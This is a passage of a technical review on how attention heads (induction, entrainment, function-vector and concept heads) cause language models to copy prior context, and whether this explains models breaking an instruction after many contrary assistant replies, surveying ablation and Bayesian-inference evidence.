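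To test the group, Wang showed the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The drop in prediction error from the first block to the second measures copying, since nothing else makes random tokens predictable. Fixing the five induction heads at their average outputs removed 60.8% of this drop. Fixing all 30 heads in the group removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads from the same layers. Most of the other 25 heads did little when ablated individually, so they probably act as backups or support the five in earlier layers. An experiment that ablates only the top-scoring heads may therefore leave a lot of copying intact, so copying could still be the cause if the model breaks an instruction afterwards.

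Ablating a larger group has its own drawbacks. Wang replicated the result in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but in the larger ones the group could contain more than half of the heads in a layer. In another experiment, Wang deleted two of the 4,096 dimensions in Pythia-6.9B's vectors. This removed 89.5% of the copying gain, but it also raised the prediction error on ordinary text by 8.6 nats (the natural-log unit of error), making the correct next token thousands of times less probable on average. Because the general damage was so severe, the experiment is weak evidence about copying in particular.

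### Contextual entrainment

An induction head needs a match, but a token can become more probable without one. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, placed a short context before a factual question and measured how much the context changed the logit of a token:

Δ = logit(token | context and question) − logit(token | question alone)

In one case, giving only the random word "Promotion" as context before asking what colour mangoes are on the inside made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Niu and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, and when the context stated related or unrelated facts. Tokens from the context that would normally have a probability between 0.001% and 0.1% became 10 to 100 times as likely. They rarely became the most likely token, but the effect could matter when two answers are already close in probability.

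False statements raised the probability of their last word more than true ones did. Niu and colleagues therefore describe entrainment as a mechanical effect that meaning can strengthen or weaken.

In the "USA" and "EU" conversation, entrainment should make both answers more likely, because the instruction contains "USA". It would favour the pattern only if repetition strengthened it. Niu and colleagues' results don't show whether it does, because their contexts contained a single fact or token rather than 50 copies of the same word.

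To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. The training rewarded widening the gap between the logits of the correct answer and the distracting one, and turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, it turned off 36 heads. On questions not used to train the switches, the context normally raised the distracting answer's logit by 4.2, but by only 0.1 with those heads off. The model's performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation barely changed.

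These heads can promote words associated with the context, as well as repeat tokens from it. In one example, the prompt contained the false statement that the capital of Germany is Moscow, followed by a question about the capital of Nigeria. The intact model ranked "Berlin" second and "Moscow" fourth, although "Berlin" wasn't in the prompt. With the heads off, "Berlin" dropped to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th.

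### Separate heads for each relation, or shared ones

Niu and colleagues repeated the search for 15 kinds of factual relation, such as companies and their headquarters or fruits and their colours. Each search found a different set of 30 to 110 heads, or roughly 3% to 11% of the total. They concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, although the sets partly overlapped. Heads that handle only capital cities couldn't explain an instruction-pattern conflict in which a model repeats "EU" in answer to every kind of question.

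Two later studies found more sharing of heads. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how much the average log-probability of a whole sentence rises when that sentence has already appeared in the prompt. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. In each version, they ran a separate head search for each of 16 relations and kept the heads that at least half of the searches selected. These shared heads made up 2% to 4% of all heads.

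Turning off the shared heads reduced entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11 on average, while turning off the same number of random heads left it at 2.01. Turning off the sets of heads found for individual relations reduced it to 0.05. But on questions without any context, turning off these relation-specific sets lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the shared heads. The shared heads therefore account for about half of the effect, and the heads that must be turned off to remove the rest are more involved in answering the questions.

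*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) used 19 types of word relation and prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". In Llama-3.1-8B, Zheng and Shi searched for 80 heads on each type separately and then 80 on a mixture of all the types. The extra first sentence weakens the model's preference for the correct answer, and they measured how much of that loss ablating the heads reversed, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning all of it. The mixed set scored 1.46 on average, the sets for individual types 1.40, and random heads around zero or below. Scores above 1 mean that ablation did more than reverse the effect of the extra sentence, so the heads probably affect the choice between the two answers in other ways too.

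Zheng and Shi's stronger evidence for sharing is that a separate set had, on average, about 33 of its 80 heads in common with the mixed set, against 6 expected by chance. They also found that 75 of the 80 heads in the mixed set appeared in at least one separate set. This is weaker evidence because 19 sets of 80 heads, chosen at random from the model's 1,024, would include about 63 of them. Some specialisation remained, since a set worked much better on its own type of relation than on others. Zheng and Shi obtained similar results in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They included only single-token answers and cases where the extra sentence clearly worsened the model's performance.

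Neither study separates entrainment from ordinary induction. In the example about Japan and China, "Tokyo" follows the first "is", and the prompt ends with another "is", which is the kind of match an induction head uses. Liu and Chu measure the probability of each word in a sentence given the words before it, so from the second word onwards, the preceding words also match the earlier copy. Some of the shared heads may therefore be induction heads. The best evidence that entrainment is a separate effect comes from Niu and colleagues' random words, where nothing in the prompt matches.

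### Whether larger models copy less

Liu and Chu report that entrainment weakens as models grow. They tested 26 models from seven families and compared sizes within four of those families. In the Qwen3 family, repeating an opinion statement raised its average log-probability per token by 3.91 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and by 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter one. An earlier appearance therefore made each token about 50 times as likely in the smallest model and 29 times as likely in the largest, a modest decline. With false statements about the subject of the question, entrainment instead rose slightly with size.

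Results for single tokens are more mixed. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested seven Cerebras-GPT models ranging from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost from a random token rose from 0.82 to 1.97 logits, while the boost from a false statement, such as that the capital of Germany is Munich, fell from 9.69 to 2.30. According to their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in model size multiplies the random-token effect by about 1.65 and reduces the false-statement effect by more than half. The Pythia models showed the same two trends.

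Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at both reproducing patterns and filtering out claims that conflict with what they learned in training. A random token contains no claim to filter out. But they measured only outputs, and did not check whether separate heads perform these two functions.

The two studies disagree about false statements, where the effect fell fourfold in one and rose slightly in the other. Kukreja and colleagues measured a single next token in models from 2023, while Liu and Chu measured whole sentences in mostly newer models. It isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement. The random-token result may be more relevant to conflicts between an instruction and a pattern. "EU" has no bearing on who wrote *Anna Karenina*, so a larger model may gain little from filtering it out. But neither study included an instruction to avoid the repeated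 text.

### Repetition loops and "induction head toxicity"

Copying a phrase can also make a model more likely to copy it again, because each repetition gives its induction heads another match. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes a tight loop, in which the model repeats a short phrase word for word until it runs out of space, from a list whose entries all become the same answer. It separately treats "doom looping", in which the model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing one uncertain fact without settling it. Copying exact tokens is a natural explanation for the tight loop but a much less obvious one for doom looping.

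Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, propose that repetition loops occur when induction heads dominate the output. They asked five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to repeat a token a set number of times, from 2 to 512. For counts above eight, they supplied the first eight copies themselves. The models usually exceeded the requested number, by far more when it was large. This resembles a conflict between an instruction and a pattern, because the instruction sets a stopping point while the growing run of copies favours continuing.

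To measure dominance, Wang and colleagues first used activation patching on random sequences to calculate how much each head restores a copied token's logit. They classed the top 2% as induction heads. The toxicity ratio at a given step is the sum of these heads' effects divided by the sum for all heads, ignoring signs:

τ = Σ over induction heads of |I| / Σ over all heads of |I|

They call a step toxic if τ is at least 0.65. They argue that toxicity sustains itself because dominant induction heads make the next token more predictable, which adds to the repetition and makes copying an even better strategy at the following step.

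The feedback is plausible, but Wang and colleagues don't establish that induction heads cause the loops. They chose the heads for their importance in copying, so it is partly expected that these heads account for a large share of the effect during repetition. They also say that induction heads suppress the other heads, but the heads' direct contributions to the logits add up, so a large contribution can outweigh the rest without suppressing them. Their formal result is that uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) falls by at least a certain amount at every toxic step, which can hold only for a limited number of steps because entropy can't fall below zero.

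The experiments also leave open the possibility that the models overshot because they lost count. Wang and colleagues argue against this because the models overshot more often than they stopped early, but a model that had lost count could overshoot too. The models tended to stop early when the token was rare. Induction should work for any token, so something else must explain the difference between common and rare tokens.

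A post on LessWrong reports that ablating induction heads increases local repetition in GPT-2 small, with similar results in GPT-2 medium. This counts against a simple version of the toxicity hypothesis, in which induction heads cause loops and removing them should reduce repetition. However, these are small, old models, and other heads may have taken over or overcompensated.

The cause may also differ from one loop to another. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the openings of ordinary sentences and always took the most probable next token. The models fell into a loop in 82% of cases. To compare these loops with identical text produced by copying, they made a second set of prompts that presented each looped phrase twice, so that the model would copy it.

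When the 1.4-billion-parameter model began repeating itself after ordinary text, its confidence was high from the first repetition, and nearly all its heads contributed a little. After a phrase presented twice, its confidence started low and rose steeply over the next few cycles. Two heads were active in both cases, but they peaked later after ordinary text, once the output itself contained repetitions. Copying may therefore take over a loop that something else started. In the loops that followed a repeated phrase, some heads promoted tokens that would break the cycle, and this effect grew with each repetition. Mahaut and Franzon calculated each head's direct contribution to the output but did not ablate any heads, so these differences are correlational.

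Feed-forward layers also contribute to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared where induction heads and individual feed-forward neurons associated with repetition occur. In Gemma-2B, which has 18 layers, their locations partly overlapped, but the neurons were most common in the last layer and the induction heads in layer 14. In Pythia and LLaMA, the locations did not match closely.

Some researchers look for the cause in the training data instead. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes experiments in which models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition. It also describes work that traces the problem to trained components such as induction heads. These explanations are compatible, since repetitive training text could strengthen the copying heads. To establish a cause, researchers have to train their own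 models, so their experiments cover only a few models and training methods. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that loops became less severe as models grew and instruction data improved, then returned in models trained to write out their reasoning. The training data for these reasoning models contains many cyclical steps, such as rechecking an earlier answer.

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens already in the text, whatever is causing the repetition. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* found that a penalty of 1.15 or more reduced loops in several cases. At 1.30, however, one model could no longer write a program in Rust. In 22 of 30 attempts, its output reached the maximum length, and the syntax got steadily worse along the way.

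## How models copy a task rather than words

In one of Camassa and Shiller's conditions, a model is told to translate into Russian, but its earlier replies are translations into French. When the model continues translating into French, an induction head can supply only some of the words, because the earlier replies share a task rather than a wording.

### Function vectors

A function vector is an activation that stands for a task and makes a model perform it when a researcher adds it to another prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built these vectors from the outputs of a few attention heads:

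1. They gave the model prompts with pairs that demonstrate a task, such as English words and their French translations, followed by a new English word. They averaged each head's output at the final position over many such prompts.
2. They shuffled the translations, so that the examples no longer showed the task. On these prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
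3. They averaged this score over many tasks, kept the highest-scoring heads (10 of the 448 in GPT-J) and added up those heads' average outputs for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task: v = Σ ā_h, where ā_h is the average output of head h.
4. They added v to the model's vector at the final position of another prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including translating into French, giving antonyms and naming capital cities. It covers only words that the model got right when it had ten correct examples.

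| Model | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 6% | 58% | 39% | 91% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 7% | 57% | 33% | 91% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8% | 84% | 52% | 97% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "x" means' with an antonym of x 55% of the time with the antonym vector added and 1.5% of the time without it. The effect disappeared when Todd and colleagues added a vector in the late layers, so the vector probably starts a computation that later layers carry out. Function vectors often encode the kind of words the task produces, but this information alone wasn't enough to reproduce their effect.

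At the final position, the selected heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads do. In the Russian and French conversation, they could attend to the French replies and output a vector for "translate into French". But injecting a vector shows only that it is sufficient to make the model perform the task. The choice of heads also depends on the method. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selected heads by how far their outputs on a task differ from their usual average. On one task, only two of its ten heads were among the ten that Todd and colleagues' method selected, yet the vector from its heads worked at least as well.

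### Ablating function-vector heads and induction heads separately

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested which kind of attention head models rely on when they learn a task from examples. They studied 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction on repeated random tokens and for its function-vector effect on 26 tasks. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of heads with averages and measured accuracy on 19 other tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

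Ablating either kind of head lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads did, and ablating function-vector heads lowered it the most. The top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five. But the two kinds are still hard to separate, because the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An experiment that ablates induction heads can therefore remove function-vector heads as well.

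Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations, but when they ablated induction heads, they spared any that were also in the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. The two kinds of heads had similar effects only in the smallest model.

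This result could explain part of the damage that Crosbie and Shutova found after ablating induction heads, since some of those heads may also have carried function vectors. It is compatible with what Olsson and colleagues found, because they measured how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early on. Yin and Steinhardt also found that, by that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models.

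The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads because they made correct answers more likely in prompts with ten examples, then tested them on similar prompts with different tasks. They selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. No prompt contained an instruction that opposed the examples. The result is therefore more relevant to the French translations than to "EU", where the answer that continues the pattern is already in the prompt and a head can copy it.

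### Copying a meaning without its wording

A model that translates also has to move the meaning of the question to the position where it writes the answer. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found attention heads that do this for single words and named them concept induction heads.

Feucht and colleagues used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). The prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random tokens again. At the last of these, an ordinary induction head raises the probability of "w". They looked for heads that already had information about "ax" at this point. To find them, they patched each head's output from that position into a prompt with an unrelated first half, then measured how much more likely "ax" became after "w". A head that passes this test probably carries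 the whole word. These heads also tend to attend to the last token of a word, whereas ordinary induction heads attend to the token they are about to copy.

Feucht and colleagues then gave models lists of ten words, each followed by a second list that repeated the words, translated them or changed them in some other way. In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. Ablating the heads that copy tokens destroyed the model's ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, so it has two ways to copy them. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but Pythia-6.9b's results were less clear.

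When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token-copying heads, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied exactly. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and rearranged the rest of the sentence. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression with the same purpose. These are individual examples, and the researchers chose 32 heads because ablating that many produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. The examples still matter for experiments on conflicts between instructions and patterns. If a model stops writing "The earth is flat" after an ablation but writes "Our planet is flat" instead, it is still following the pattern, even though an exact-match score would indicate that it had stopped.

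Concept induction heads can't explain why the model chooses French over Russian, because the information they carry doesn't depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues patched these heads' outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt with a different word, and the model wrote the first prompt's word in Chinese. When they instead patched function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the second prompt's word but wrote it in English. In the Russian and French conversation, the concept heads could therefore supply the meaning of the question whichever language the model answers in, while the conflict would affect the function-vector heads. The two roles aren't fully separate, since in each of the two Llama models the same head scored highest for both.

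### Training a model to copy less

During training, induction heads appear long before function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads changed from induction heads to function-vector heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models must first learn induction to develop the more abstract mechanism.

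*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can learn tasks from examples when its training rewards copying much less. The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models on the same text. They trained one normally. For the other, called Hapax, they ignored prediction errors on any token that completed a pair of tokens from earlier in the passage. When "the Dursleys" comes up again in a Harry Potter novel, for example, Hapax isn't trained to predict "Dursleys" after "the". This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

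At the end of training, Hapax's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's. The reduced training signal can't explain the difference. Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of exclusions in random places, and it repeated tokens correctly 93.5% of the time. At that stage the ordinary model scored 93.7% and Hapax 13.3%. Only one head in Hapax had an induction score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model.

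Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 "abstractive" tasks, such as naming capital cities or translating words, in which the model has to produce an answer rather than extract it from the question. With five examples per prompt, Hapax averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. But in tasks with few possible answers, the correct one often appeared among the examples, so a model could succeed by copying it. When they removed such examples, Hapax scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%, so some of the ordinary model's apparent ability to infer tasks had been copying. The change was largest on three tasks about whole sentences, where the ordinary model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

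Function-vector heads and concept induction heads still formed in Hapax, and the function-vector heads still mattered for its performance, so strong copying doesn't seem necessary for learning a task from examples. The evidence is limited because the main results come from one training run per model, accuracy on the translation tasks was only 4% to 6%, and Hapax could still copy somewhat. However, a run with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. None of these models had post-training, so the experiment can't show whether a model that copies less would follow an instruction for longer. If the French pattern depends on a function vector, there is little reason to expect that copying less would help.

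### Whether instructions and examples produce the same vector

If instructions and examples produced task vectors through the same heads, conflicting instructions and examples would compete to determine what those heads output. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from short instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". In place of shuffled examples, they used text unrelated to the task that was about as long and as probable as the instruction. They compared the resulting vectors with those extracted from examples, across about 50 simple tasks.

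In the best models, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction or examples from below 20% to above 50%. But these vectors came from mostly different heads than the vectors made from examples. The two methods shared seven of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B. Four is still more than chance, since two random sets of 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share fewer than one on average. The effects of examples were also concentrated in a small set of heads, while those of instructions were more spread out.

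Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either one. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the two carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit may come from making a stronger intervention.

Vectors from examples already worked in base models, but vectors from instructions worked much better after post-training. In the OLMo 2 models, supervised fine-tuning and preference training each improved the instruction vectors, while the final reinforcement learning stage changed them little. Post-training seemed to leave the heads for examples largely unchanged. An assistant may therefore have an older mechanism for inferring a task from examples and a newer one for following instructions, and both may influence its output when the examples and instructions conflict.

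In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, the instruction and the examples always described the same task, so they never conflicted. The closest test added an instruction vector to a prompt with ten randomly labelled examples, where the vector generally worked poorly. But random labels don't establish a competing task, so this test didn't create a conflict between an instruction and a pattern. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, and another extraction method might find a shared representation that theirs missed.

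### Each contrary reply as evidence

On the inference account, every French reply that the user accepts is evidence that French is the real task. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe how examples affect a model with Bayes' rule. Applied to a conflict, and treating the replies as independent given the task, the rule is:

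log [P(pattern | replies) / P(instruction | replies)] = log [P(pattern) / P(instruction)] + Σ log [P(reply_i | pattern) / P(reply_i | instruction)]

The first term on the right is the log of the prior odds. The prior odds are how much more likely the pattern is than the instruction before any replies. Each reply adds the log of its likelihood ratio, which compares the reply's probability under the two tasks.

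Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 that the user wants the instruction followed, and each contrary reply is five times as likely if the user wants the pattern continued instead. Four replies favour the pattern by 5⁴ = 625 to 1, so the user still more likely wants the instruction followed. A fifth reply raises that to 3,125 to 1, which makes it more likely that the user wants the pattern.

In the earlier illustration of a single copying head, the boost to "EU" could never exceed 7.05 logits. Prior odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to 6.9 logits, so the two mechanisms can start with an instruction of the same strength. These are the probabilities of following the pattern, with invented numbers in both cases:

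| Contrary replies | Inference | One copying head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8% |
| 3 | 11% | 27% |
| 4 | 38% | 32% |
| 5 | 76% | 35% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 42% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 51% |
| No limit | 100% | 54% |

After one reply, the copying head has more influence than accumulating evidence does, but it needs 29 replies to outweigh the instruction and never outweighs it by much. The head could never outweigh an instruction worth eight logits, but accumulating evidence would do so on the fifth reply. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) states the general result that, as examples accumulate, the Bayesian law puts all the probability on the task that predicts them best. Under that law, enough contrary replies will outweigh an instruction of any strength.

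That conclusion depends on each reply being independent evidence. Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance that, if the user wants the instruction followed, a single cause produced all the contrary replies, such as a fault or somebody inserting them. The replies then have a probability of at least 1% under the instruction, however many there are, so their combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 100. If the prior odds favor the instruction by 1,000 to 1, no number of replies would make the pattern more likely than the instruction. Llama 3.3 70B's resistance to repeated phrases is therefore compatible with both inference and a bounded copying boost, and the shape of the curve alone can't distinguish them.

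Bigelow and colleagues found that evidence accumulates more slowly than the simple formula implies. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions like a person with a particular trait or belief, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. As the number of exchanges grew, the probability that the model answered that way rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off in an S-shaped curve. The log odds grew with N^(1−α) rather than with N, where α is a fitted number that makes later examples count for less. If α were 0.5 in the example above, the pattern would take over at the 19th reply instead of the fifth.

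They also steered the model towards or away from the trait, and treated this as a change in the prior odds. Steering shifted the whole curve, and the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. This strongly supports the formula as a description of behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model infers what anyone wants, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. The model rarely expressed these traits by default, but the prompts contained no instruction against them.

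Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, connect this account to vectors inside the model. They trained small transformers on sequences of rolls from different biased dice, each with its own fixed probabilities. Partway through a sequence, the model's internal vector was approximately

h ≈ μ + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν

where μ is an average over all dice, θ_k is a vector for die k, and ν represents the latest roll. The weights β_k add up to one and closely matched the probability of each die given the rolls so far. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern for personas in an instruction-tuned language model, where the weights shifted as evidence accumulated.

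If conflicts work in the same way, the model's internal vector would be a mixture of "translate into Russian" and "translate into French", and each French reply would shift the mixture towards French. Function vectors would then be how the model carries out its inference about the user, rather than an alternative to that inference. Ablating function-vector heads could therefore restore the Russian translations even if the model had switched to French because of what it inferred about the user.

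### Telling the model that the replies were inserted

Under the inference account, earlier replies are no longer evidence of what the user wants if the model knows that someone inserted them, so the likelihood ratio for each should be close to one. Simple copying doesn't predict this change, because a copying head could still find the "EU" tokens.

Camassa and Shiller ran such a test. The user's first message explained that the assistant's outputs would be hardcoded to the pattern, that the hardcoding would stop at some point, and that the model should always follow the instruction. They tested six models on only the "USA" and "EU" condition, using random sampling and 15 trials per model at each number of replies.

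| Model | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |
| Mean | 40% | 48% |

Five of the six models followed the instruction more often, as the inference account predicts, but the average gain of 8 percentage points was far from statistically significant (p = 0.56). GPT-5.2's starting rate was much higher than its 10% in the main experiment, which suggests it was using written reasoning here.

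Camassa and Shiller attribute the fall in Llama 3.3 70B to noise from the small number of trials, but a drop from 15 successes to 8 would be unlikely by chance even with only 15 trials per rate (p is about 0.006), and each rate combines several sets of 15. The explanation in the prompt mentions "EU" and describes it as the assistant's output, so Llama may have read it as a second instruction. The extra mention could also have made "EU" more likely through contextual entrainment.

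The improvement in the other models isn't clear evidence for inference over copying either. The added text repeated the instruction and told the model to take care, so it may have made "USA" more likely without changing how the model interpreted the replies. A better control would add the same reminder without revealing that the replies were inserted.

The remaining failures don't rule out inference about the user's wishes either. The message said that "At some point the hardcoding will stop", but not when, so after a long run of "EU" a model could reasonably predict that the next reply would be hardcoded too. Camassa and Shiller could have removed this ambiguity by announcing, just before the final question, that the hardcoding had ended. If a model that understood the announcement still answered "EU", inference would be a poor explanation.

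## Do the copying heads cause the violation? Evidence from interventions

To test whether copying heads cause the violation, researchers could switch them off in the "USA" and "EU" conversation. They could first identify the heads on unrelated text, such as repeated random tokens, so that the choice of heads doesn't depend on the outcome. They would then ablate the heads and ask the final question. The experiment would support copying as a cause if it produced all of these results:

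- The model answers "USA" more often, and the logit of "USA" rises relative to that of "EU".
- Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers has little effect.
- The model can still follow the instruction when there are no contrary replies.

Without the last result, we could not rule out that the model stopped answering "EU" only because it could no longer answer properly. For this reason, *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026), a study of how models represent instructions, treats competence at the task as a confound. It also measures whether a reply is the kind of answer the instruction asks for, even if the answer is wrong. By that measure, a poor Russian translation still follows an instruction to translate into Russian.

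No published study appears to have intervened on copying heads to test whether they cause the violation. Camassa and Shiller propose induction heads only as an interpretation of their results, and they ran most of their models through an online service that gives no access to activations. They cite Yin and Steinhardt in support, but Yin and Steinhardt's ablations involved no opposing instruction and pointed to function-vector heads more than induction heads. The closest interventions come from research on other kinds of conflict.

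### Heads that copy false labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested models on false examples that conflicted with the models' own knowledge. They gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a text-classification task and swapped the labels consistently, so that every text of one class had the label of another. After 40 examples, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, was 28 percentage points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the swapped label over other wrong ones, so it was following the examples rather than guessing.

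To find where this happened, Halawi and colleagues converted the vectors at intermediate layers directly into logits. In GPT-J, the predictions with correct and swapped labels were similar in the early layers, then diverged between layers 13 and 14. Zeroing all the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with swapped labels from 37% to 48%, while zeroing the feed-forward networks there raised it only to 38%. In GPT-NeoX, however, zeroing the late attention heads slightly lowered accuracy.

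Halawi and colleagues then looked for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the current one and make those labels more likely. They scored each head by

PM = Σ_same a(x, y_i) − (1 / (L − 1)) Σ_other a(x, y_i)

where a(x, y_i) is the attention from the current item x to the label y_i of example i, and L is the number of labels. The sums cover examples from the same class as x and from other classes. In a toy task where plants had the label "sport", a high-scoring head at "beet" attended to "sport" after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". These heads therefore copy a label word for word but find it by matching categories, whereas an ordinary induction head needs a matching token.

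Zeroing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels by 38.9% on average over 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct labels fell only slightly, and zeroing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The researchers chose the heads using only the toy task, so selection on the test data can't explain the result. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the difference for random heads was about zero.

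This is good evidence that a few heads contribute to copying false labels, but most of the gap remained. The ablation was less effective when only half the labels were swapped, reducing the gap by 15% on average, and on one hate-speech dataset it widened the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the responsible components, or that zeroing the heads may itself have lowered accuracy.

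The experiment doesn't separate copying from task inference either, because a model could infer the consistent swap as a rule. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports this reading. It studies off-by-one addition, in which the answer to every example sum is off by one, and argues that models handle both this task and false labels by working out the usual answer, then applying a change inferred from the examples. It also finds two more groups of heads involved in processing false examples. The false induction heads could therefore be carrying out an inferred rule.

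Halawi and colleagues provide some evidence that the model wasn't simply learning new names for the classes. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", predictions from the intermediate layers were no longer better than random, so the usual meanings of the labels mattered. But GPT-J had no instruction to ignore the examples, and no post-training that might have led it to give such an instruction much weight.

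### One misleading example among several

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies prompts whose examples disagree with one another. In one of its two tasks, the model must infer an arithmetic operation, such as addition, from solved examples and apply it to a new problem. The researchers changed one example so that it followed a different operation, such as multiplication.

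A single bad example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average across four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and by up to 58 points. Models still made these errors when seven of the eight examples were good. When the bad example caused Qwen3-4B to change a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer followed the bad example's operation 81% of the time. Repetition can't explain this, because that operation appeared only once.

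Classifiers trained on the activations could detect both operations in the early and middle layers, but the model's confidence in either one developed only in the late layers. Jiao and colleagues therefore looked for two kinds of heads. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend heavily to one example, and their output changes a lot when that example is bad. Each head's score is its attention to the example multiplied by the relative change in its output, ‖o_bad − o_good‖ / ‖o_good‖. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, are the heads whose support for the correct operation over the wrong one falls most when the example is changed from good to bad.

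The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the arithmetic task after the researchers ablated eight heads of each kind. The prompt contained one bad example.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

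These are relative figures, so an 11% improvement on an accuracy of 50% would be about 5.5 percentage points. Only two of the 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads produced the improvements of over 10% that Jiao and colleagues emphasise. For Qwen3-4B, no combination improved accuracy by more than 2%. The contrast with random heads is more convincing, since ablating random heads lowered accuracy in every model. Some of the effect also carried over between tasks. Ablating ten susceptible heads found using a task about invented words improved accuracy on the arithmetic task by 3.8% on average.

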